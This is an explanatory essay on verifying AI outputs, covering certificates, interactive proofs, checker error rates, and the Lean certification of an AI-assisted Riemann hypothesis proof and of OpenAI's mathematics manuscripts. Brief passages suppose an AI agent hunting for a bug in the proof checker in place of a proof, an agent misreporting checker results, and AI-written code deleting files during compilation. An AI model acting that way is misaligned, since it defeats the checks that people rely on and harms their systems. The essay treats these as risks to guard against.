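# Making AI outputs checkable so that trust can rest on verification

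## What makes an AI's output checkable

An AI system's output is checkable when someone can tell whether it is right by examining the output and any supporting material, such as a proof, a set of tests, a citation or a step-by-step derivation, without knowing anything about the system. The alternative is to trust the system itself because of its past accuracy, its developer's reputation, or what engineers know about how it was built. Most people rely on both kinds of trust every day, for example when they trust a pharmacist because of their licence and record, or a restaurant bill because they can check the arithmetic.

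A model's track record is an average, so knowing that it gets 90% of such questions right does not tell a user whether a particular answer is among the other 10%. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about machine learning generally, noting that average accuracy gives no guarantee for any fixed input. Knowing for certain which system produced the answer is not enough either. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes trusted computers that attach a certificate to a response, showing that a particular program computed it from a particular prompt. The certificate rules out tampering, but a response can have a valid certificate and still be wrong because the model made a mistake.

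Checking an AI's output involves four things. The claim is what the system asserts. The artifact is what it provides so that others can check the claim. The checker is the person, program or AI model that examines the artifact and accepts or rejects it. The specification is the exact statement of what the output has to achieve. It is easy to overlook because in everyday cases, such as checking a restaurant bill, it is so obvious that nobody writes it down.

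### A factorisation anyone can check

In 1644 the French priest Marin Mersenne listed the exponents n up to 257 for which he claimed 2^n − 1 is prime, meaning that it has no factors except 1 and itself. Conrad (2018), in *The Biggest Known Prime Number*, counts five mistakes in Mersenne's claim and notes that mathematicians needed over 250 years to settle it. One mistake was including 67. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but his method did not produce its other factors.

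The modern form of that method, the Lucas–Lehmer test, starts from 4 and repeatedly squares, subtracts 2 and takes the remainder after dividing by the number being tested. For an odd prime p, the number 2^p − 1 is prime exactly when term p − 1 of this sequence is zero. Conrad applies the test to 2^11 − 1 = 2047. The tenth term is 1736, so 2047 is composite, but 1736 gives no clue to the factors 23 and 89. Anyone checking such a result for 2^67 − 1 would have to repeat 65 rounds of squaring on numbers of up to 21 digits.

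Cole (1903) mentions in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* that Lucas announced, on a single page of his *Théorie des nombres*, that his calculations indicated 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were composite. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1, but R. E. Powers proved in 1911 that 2^89 − 1 is prime. Both claims came from the same author and apparently the same method, and a reader in 1900 could not have told which was correct without redoing the work.

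Cole, an American mathematician, found the factors of 2^67 − 1. He first searched the whole numbers up to sixteen million for a factor and found none. Then he looked for two squares whose difference is 2^67 − 1, because a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b). Constraints on remainders narrowed a to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384, and x = 287 worked. The factors are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. According to a note from the Mathematical Association of America, Cole presented the result in 1903 without speaking, by calculating 2^67 − 1 and then multiplying the two factors. According to the same note, he later said the search had taken "three years of Sundays", but Conrad puts a question mark beside this story.

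The claim here is that 2^67 − 1 is composite, and the artifact is the pair of factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can be the checker. The specification is the definition of "composite": the number must be the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. If the product comes to 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, the claim is true, whatever one thinks of Cole or his method. A small change in the claim would spoil this. Had the claim been that these are the *prime* factors, the multiplication would no longer settle it, since it leaves open whether either factor splits further. (Neither does.)

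A claim that a number is prime needs a different kind of artifact, because there is no pair of factors to show. Vaughan Pratt described one, called a certificate, in 1975. To show that n is prime, the prover supplies a number a and the prime factors q of n − 1. The checker confirms that a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n, and that a^((n−1)/q) does not, for each q. For 229 the certificate is a = 6 with 228 = 2² × 3 × 19, so the checker raises 6 to the powers 228, 114, 76 and 12. It must also confirm that each q is prime, using smaller certificates of the same kind. A checker that skips this step will accept 85 as prime if given a = 4 and the false prime factorisation 84 = 6 × 14, although 85 is 5 × 17.

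A company's claim that a strategy is "the best plan" has no certificate, because the company has neither a closed list of options nor an agreed measure of success and so cannot state exactly what a certificate would have to prove. Some claims about the best option do have certificates. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) lists them for shortest paths and maximum flows, where the number of possibilities is vast but the network is fixed and "shortest" is a number. Factoring is also unusual in how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. It is much less clear whether judging is easier than producing in general.

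### From interactive proofs to proof-carrying output

Computer scientists began to study this division of labour for its own sake in the 1980s. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gave the prover, who produces the proof, unlimited computing power and restricted the verifier to computations of manageable length. The two exchange messages, and the verifier may make random choices. The system must meet two conditions, now called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true statement with overwhelming probability. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful or dishonest, has more than a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. In the strict sense, a sound checker never accepts a wrong output, but an interactive proof system allows some probability of error,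 which repetition can make arbitrarily small.

In their first example, which is also a claim of absence, the prover claims that no square leaves remainder y when divided by x, where x and y have no common factor. The verifier picks a random number z and secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the remainder of z² when divided by x, and on tails the remainder of z² times y. The prover has to say which it was. If the claim is true, only the heads message is the remainder of a square, and a strong enough prover can tell the two apart. If the claim is false, the messages look exactly alike and the prover can only guess. The verifier has to trust only its own random choices, and a false claim passes twenty rounds less than once in a million attempts.

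*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) took a similar approach to ordinary software, called program result checking. Proving a program correct on all inputs is hard, and a user often cares about only one input. A research grant abstract on Grantome, a grants database, describes a program that decides whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. If the program answers yes and supplies the relabelling, the user can apply it and see whether the networks match. If it answers no, the user can check the answer with an interactive proof, repeatedly scrambling one of the two networks at random and asking the program which one it was.

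*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) requires an unknown supplier to prove that its program is safe to run. A cryptographic signature could establish who wrote the program, but Necula called this weak "because of its dependency on personal authority", since trusted people also make errors and sometimes act maliciously. Instead, the recipient publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. A short, fast program on the recipient's side validates the proof. The recipient has to trust the validator and the policy, but not the supplier. If someone tampers with the code on the way, either validation fails or the altered code is still safe.

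McConnell and colleagues wanted certifying algorithms to become the normal kind. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with every answer, which proves that the answer is correct. Without one, they write, the user is "at the mercy of the program". For example, a certifying algorithm can test whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. It returns either the colouring or a closed loop with an odd number of links, which makes such a colouring impossible. Blum and Kannan had mainly checked programs in their standard form, whereas the designer of a certifying algorithm has to think of the witness in advance. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred such algorithms. They also wanted the user to be able to understand *why* the witness proves the answer, a requirement that later work often drops.

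The old argument for certificates is more pressing for language models, because nobody can prove a large neural network correct on all inputs. In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford proposed that a model completing a programmer's code should also supply a proof of some chosen safety property. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to decisions in general and call it proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a rule that a computer can check against an input and an output. The AI system returns its answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer satisfies the rule, and independent validators check the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, rule, output, proof, validator version and time on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The user reveals the proof only if an auditor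 asks. Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax computation, self-driving car compliance and the transparency of recommendations.

The design does not cover free-form prose, which excludes most of what people ask language models for. It also does not check whether the inputs are authentic or the rule is correct. A proof can establish that a tax bill follows from the income reported on a form even if that income is false.

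### The chance that an accepted output is correct

Most checkers are less reliable than multiplication, and then it matters how often they err. Let p be the share of a system's outputs that are correct and c the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The chance that an accepted output is correct is then

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

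Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct outputs (c = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10), and is given 1,000 outputs. If 80% of them are correct (p = 0.8), it accepts 760 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, so 97% of what it accepts is correct. If p = 0.2, the same checker accepts 190 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones, so only 70% of what it accepts is correct. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the relation in terms of odds. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by c/f, here 9.5, whatever those odds were before. Accepted outputs are therefore less reliable on hard problems, where p is low and people most want a check. To match the 97% at p = 0.2, with c unchanged, the checker would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.6%.

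Having the system retry until an answer passes does not avoid this problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that, with unlimited retries, accuracy settles at the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is the quantity in the formula.

The formula also treats f as a single number, but f can depend on the kind of error. Casting out nines, a schoolroom check on multiplication, is an example. One adds up the digits of each factor until a single digit remains, multiplies the results, reduces again, and compares that with the product reduced the same way. Cole's two factors and their product all reduce to 1, so his result passes. A wrong product picked at random passes about one time in nine, but a product with two digits swapped always passes, so the check is nearly worthless for a clerk who tends to swap digits. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*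 (2026) models the same problem in AI systems, where f varies from case to case and a check's value depends on how f is spread over the errors this particular generator makes. Adding a second check may therefore add little. At p = 0.2, two independent checks of the kind above would raise the 70% to 96%, but if the second passes everything the first passed, the figure stays at 70%.

### Three ways a check can fail

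A check can fail to justify trust if the specification isn't what the user wanted, if the checker makes a mistake, or if nobody runs the check. The formula covers only the checker's mistakes, since it defines "correct" as meeting the specification.

Necula's main worked example has a specification gap. The program adds up the integers in a list, but the safety policy requires only that it stay within permitted memory when reading and return an integer, not that the integer be the sum. A program that always returned zero could therefore carry a valid proof. The policy was reasonable for Necula's purpose, which was safety, but a user who read "proved" as "adds correctly" would be wrong.

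When the checker is a person, errors depend on effort and fatigue as well as on the task. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory to a person questioning a language model, and allows for mistakes in carrying out the checks. In its example, an organiser tests the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking requirements at random. With 50 requirements and one conflict, a single spot check misses the conflict 98% of the time. More checks reduce false acceptances but add chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. Help from the model can also lead to more errors. The paper cites a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

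Skipping the check is equivalent to using a checker that accepts everything. If users check a random half of the outputs and accept the rest unchecked, then at p = 0.2 only 31% of the outputs they act on are correct, compared with 70% if they check them all. In the interview-style study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, and 51% said they do so selectively. This selection is not random. One participant reported checking only answers that "seem wrong or unclear", which misses wrong answers that seem correct and clear.

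## The Riemann hypothesis proof: certified by machine, too long to read

The zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. It equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, and thousands of published results assume that Riemann was right, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

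On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files for the proof assistant Lean, about 17 million lines, with no accompanying paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, his attempts to get a readable version from Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages, which he did not release. Reading that many pages at twenty a day would take 34 years. The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, a large library of human-reviewed mathematics written in Lean, certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem, although nobody can yet explain the whole proof.

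### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Here is a complete theorem:

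```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that, for any statements p and q, a proof h of "p and q" yields a proof of "q and p". The second line gives that proof. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p followed by a proof of q. Here h.1 is the proof of p and h.2 is the proof of q, so ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ is a proof of "q and p". Lean would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because it begins with a proof of p where the statement needs a proof of q.

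Other kinds of statement work the same way. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that something holds for all numbers is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number.

For a hard theorem, people and AI models rarely write the full expression. They write commands, which Lean expands into an expression. The kernel, the small part of Lean that alone determines whether a proof is valid, then works out the expression's type and compares it with the theorem's statement. A mistake in the commands or the expansion cannot make an invalid proof pass, because the kernel checks only the resulting expression.

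The length of a proof doesn't affect the kernel's verdict, because the kernel checks one declaration (a definition or a theorem) at a time. Later declarations can use earlier ones by name. A human referee gets tired and may accept a step on page 900 that they would have questioned on page 3, but the kernel applies the same rules to every one of the Riemann proof's almost 1.5 million declarations.

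The kernel receives only expressions and types, so it checks a proof the same way whether it comes from an unknown amateur, a famous professor or an AI model that often makes mistakes. The check is reliable only if the kernel has no bug that lets a false proof pass. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the worry that an AI agent might look for such a bug instead of a proof, but has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

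### Buzzard's four questions

The claim that a proof is "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a procedure for judging such claims in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. His first question is whether the statement written in Lean means the same as the one in ordinary mathematical language. The other three are whether Lean can compile the code, whether the code proves that statement and not some other, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities organised their certificate around these questions.

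The first needs a human reader, because a proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. Buzzard gives a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false only because Lean counts zero as a natural number. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities could rely on a definition already in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The definition had been public for more than a year before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, unless the zero is a negative even number or 1.

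Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how the exception for 1 came about. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function needs a value everywhere, and the construction in Mathlib happens to give it about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude 1. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem, which no kernel could have detected. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. Because the value is not 0, the exception is unnecessary, and Artificial Wasteland gives a Lean proof that the versions with and without it are equivalent.

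This statement was unusually easy to check. When Buzzard wrote, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions on top of Mathlib. Someone would have to read those lines to know whether a formal proof established the conjecture.

Dozens of people reported that the code compiled and that they had obtained the same exported proof. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded no errors in any of the 175,187 files (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He also found that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so the library had not been altered to change what "Riemann hypothesis" means. AI-written code can in theory delete a user's files while it compiles, so volunteers repeated the build in a sandbox cut off from the network and the rest of the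 machine. Maier reports that the result was the same.

Compiling does not settle the third question, because somewhere in 17 million lines the author could have redefined a term, added a convenient axiom, or left a gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. So the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the proof and found only Lean's three standard ones, which are the axiom of choice and two that govern when statements or objects count as equal.

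For the fourth question, the volunteers exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte data file, which contains no code that could run and interfere with a checker. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the file. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, a separate formal proof that assumes set theory shows that two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, can never accept an invalid proof.

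None of the checkers rejected anything, but some did not finish at first. lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped because they did not support one construction in the proof. According to Maier, Lean's own kernels were still checking the full export on the morning of 22 November, although they had already accepted every file separately.

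Because the checkers have different authors and languages, a programming error in one is unlikely to recur in another. But they share Lean's logic, so a flaw in it could cause most of them to accept a proof of a false statement. The formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron address this risk. No one can calculate a false acceptance rate from one accepted proof, so confidence rests on how the checkers work and how many of them agree. Maier quotes Sutherland as putting the chance that "anything is fishy here" at "approximately zero".

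Sutherland ran the checkers using Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, the company behind the proof. An agent could in principle misreport a result, but Sutherland published the logs, the exported proof and the commands, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs without an agent.

### What the checking cost

Buzzard had already seen that such a check can need a large computer. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and Buzzard has a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise a modern version. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalised a complete proof in 11 days. The formalisation has 13.4 million lines and follows a 1995 account of the original argument. It covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier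 formalisation by other mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. His own machine quickly ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard wrote on Xena, in *FLT* (2026), that even on that machine the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib. The code passed, and so did the comparison of statements.

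Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that building the Riemann proof from source took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Checking the exported file was much faster. The checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64, with about 50 gigabytes of memory. A university department could run these checks, though an ordinary laptop could not.

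The proof soon became even easier to check. Volunteers first tried to shrink it by deleting code that the final theorems did not use, but this removed at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite that he had made with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Jay reports that it builds in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already in place.

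A paper proof rewritten on this scale would need to be refereed again, since every cut could introduce a gap. Here, Rubinstein (2026) reported a day later in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the statements were identical to those in the original release, and that six kernels, including both of Lean's own, had accepted the proofs after a five-hour run.

### The generalised hypothesis

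The communities certified only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release contains five theorems, three of which concern Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and govern the distribution of primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes ending in 7. The generalised Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of these functions with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2.

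These three theorems passed the same machine checks as the other two. Sutherland's comparison covered all five, and Rubinstein, working separately at the University of Waterloo, compiled the whole release, listed its axioms and ran two kernels over it without errors. The three differ on Buzzard's first question, because Mathlib had no ready-made statement of the generalised hypothesis. The release supplies its own, which fewer people have examined.

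The formal statement is short and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the L-functions. Rubinstein's check explains why the formal statements mean what mathematicians mean. Artificial Wasteland tested the statements by removing their conditions one at a time. For example, one statement would be false without the requirement that the real part be greater than 0, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0. These checks are enough to count the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions as proved too. The name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" often covers much broader families of L-functions, which the release does not address.

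### Correct before anyone understands it

The Riemann proof falls far short of McConnell and colleagues' wish that users understand why a witness proves the answer. Even Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), he expects the digestion to take some time, though he thinks it helps that there is a human author to ask. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and thinks that extracting the ideas will take years.

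Readers have begun to make sense of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps. First, the proof bounds a weighted sum over primes from one side, on stretches of numbers that begin arbitrarily far out. Second, a zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict this bound, so none exists. Third, a symmetry of the zeta function rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2. Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

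Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, and it stops at the same place. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. A mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem therefore has a certified theorem and an outline of the proof, but not yet the ideas that make the hard part work.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of them. The institute has not awarded the prize for the hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), formal verification alone does not satisfy the rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and it must gain broad acceptance.

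De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and question whether such an object should be called a proof. They argue that a proof should be something people can grasp, share and learn from. A proof also gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can go through it alone.

This argument is hard to dispute on learning but weaker on depending on nobody's word. Anyone who runs a checker on the exported file can confirm the theorem without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, although they do have to trust the checker and the computer. Proofs on paper also require trust. De Toffoli and Duede themselves describe such proofs as often incomplete and full of tacit assumptions, with small mistakes not infrequent. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written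 draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

It is more useful to treat correctness and understanding as separate goods, either of which can come first. In 2019 the mathematician Peter Scholze had the ideas for a proof and wrote it down, but it was so complicated that he could not be certain it was correct. A year later he asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). With Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had both understanding and certainty before Anthropic formalised the proof. Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure of it, and he wrote that mathematically the formalisation "tells us essentially nothing". With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could be certain the proof was correct before they understood it.

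Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful even without understanding Alpöge's proof, because results that assumed it no longer depend on a conjecture. One such result, Robin's inequality, has already been derived in Lean. It limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be, and it is equivalent to the hypothesis. Volunteers joined an earlier formalisation of that equivalence to the new proof, and the combined result passed the comparison tool.

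People may also understand the proof sooner than its length suggests. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including two proofs of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the argument, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering". The magazine presented this as an exception among recent AI proofs.

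## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: what a formal check covers and what it misses

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which included the quasi-Riemann proofs, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Human referees cannot match that speed or cost, so checking the results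 depends heavily on the Lean proofs that came with some of the manuscripts.

The number of manuscripts with a formal proof depends on what is counted. Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with "some Lean code", and in the same post he counted 290 theorems with Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a *complete* Lean certificate at 42%, which is about 156 if they meant the 372 problems or 303 if they meant the manuscripts. Counts by problem and by paper differ because one problem can have several papers. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) groups 73 papers on theoretical computer science into 40 families and assigns its Lean label by family. On any of these counts, more than half of the release had no formal proof. OpenAI warned in its introduction to the files, which the catalogue quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could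 have issues."

### One wrong sign

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. To illustrate, suppose a paper finds a real number x with x² − 1 = 0, and two later papers build on that x. If the equation should have been x² + 1 = 0, no real number solves it, so the later papers rely on a number that doesn't exist, even if every step in them is correct.

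By 10 October, another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. On 12 November, Buzzard still counted three retractions.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is weak statistical evidence for formalisation, because the withdrawals all trace back to a single error. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a random error would probably have been in one of those anyway. The way Lean works is better evidence. Its kernel would have rejected the first proof at the step with the wrong sign, and the two later proofs could not have used its result.

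The kernel would accept a definition with a wrong sign because it cannot check which sign the author meant. It would then check everything that follows against that definition.

### A false statement that compiles

With the letters changed, Buzzard's two-line misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem amounts to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is greater than 2 then xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ. The statement is false because x, y and z can all be 0. It compiles all the same, because compiling a definition establishes only that its parts fit together. Adding the conditions 0 < x and 0 < y repairs it. (No condition on z is necessary, since the sum of two positive numbers is never zero.)

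This mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the statement too strong. A false statement has no proof, so anyone who tried to prove this one would find the problem. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If a slip had turned 2 < k into k < 0, no natural number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of a statement that covers no cases. Software tests have the same weakness when they check too little of what the programmer intended.

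### Lean code that proves something else

A formal statement can also be accurate but not be the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found that around 38, or roughly one in eight, had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. The presence of Lean code therefore doesn't show that a machine has checked that theorem.

One of these, manuscript 194, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, which compares the multiplicities of two related rings (a ring's multiplicity is a whole number that measures how complicated it is near a point). The written theorem does not restrict the dimension or the kind of numbers involved. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement" but not the headline result. theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested on the social network Mathstodon that the code for a manuscript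 on the homotopy hypothesis, which connects topology with higher category theory, has the same defect.

OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were incomplete. A reader would be wrong to assume that a manuscript's main theorem has been formally proved just because code accompanies it, but can avoid this mistake by comparing the theorem stated in the manuscript with the one stated in the code. For most theorems, a mathematician who knows Lean can do this easily.

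### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

The comparison gets much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts. The Hodge conjecture is about which topological features of certain geometric shapes come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which assigns a topological feature to each smaller shape. Mathlib does not have this map, which is partly why the formal statement, a proposed addition to Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* collection, needs its 10,000 extra lines. One of the withdrawn manuscripts, on Weil classes, belongs to the same area, which may help explain why it had no Lean proof.

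The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem of this kind. Finite groups describe symmetries, and each can be broken down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers can be broken down into primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formally verified proof in 2026. The theorem is stated in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, in a file that draws on more than 250,000 lines of other code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions. At 50 lines a page, that is about 110 pages, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

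Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. This reasoning works for one kind of mistake. Suppose the library's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group. The real Monster would then be a simple group missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and have no proof.

A formal check could miss mistakes in the other direction. If the formal theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, an extra entry leaves it true. An entry defined so loosely that it covered every group would make the theorem trivial. Nothing suggests that Tau Ceti contains such an entry, but somebody has to read the definitions to rule it out.

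### Navier–Stokes in two versions

The examples so far involved a gap between a formal statement and the theorem that people wanted. A formal proof can also differ from the written one. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay institute's seven, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported the announcement the next day. OpenAI's model proved that a solution to the equations can "blow up", or stop being smooth, in finite time. The company published a written proof and a Lean proof.

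In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is correct. To translate a written proof, an AI model drafts a Lean version, runs Lean on it, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure makes the model keep to the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

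They demonstrated this with ChatGPT and the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression gives 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof compiles and is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

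In the Navier–Stokes proof, they found a subtler difference. One step solves an equation Nφ = F, where N measures how a function changes along a fixed direction on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined). The solution φ can be rougher than F. According to the written proof, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound the first m derivatives of φ, but the closest Lean theorem requires bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

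The Lean proof needs five extra derivatives, one more than the written proof, because it uses a different calculation. Both proofs break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. Solving the equation enlarges wave k by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and each further bounded derivative of F means that the waves shrink by another power of |k|. In the written proof, one of the four extra derivatives offsets the enlargement, and the other three leave a sum of terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary estimate with a fourth power, which requires the fifth derivative.

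The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, a step towards showing that the equations have only one solution of a certain kind. The Lean proof derives a different bound by a different method, without using a theorem that the written proof cites. When Bastounis and colleagues directed ChatGPT to the passage containing each discrepancy, it reported the discrepancy after about three minutes. They describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

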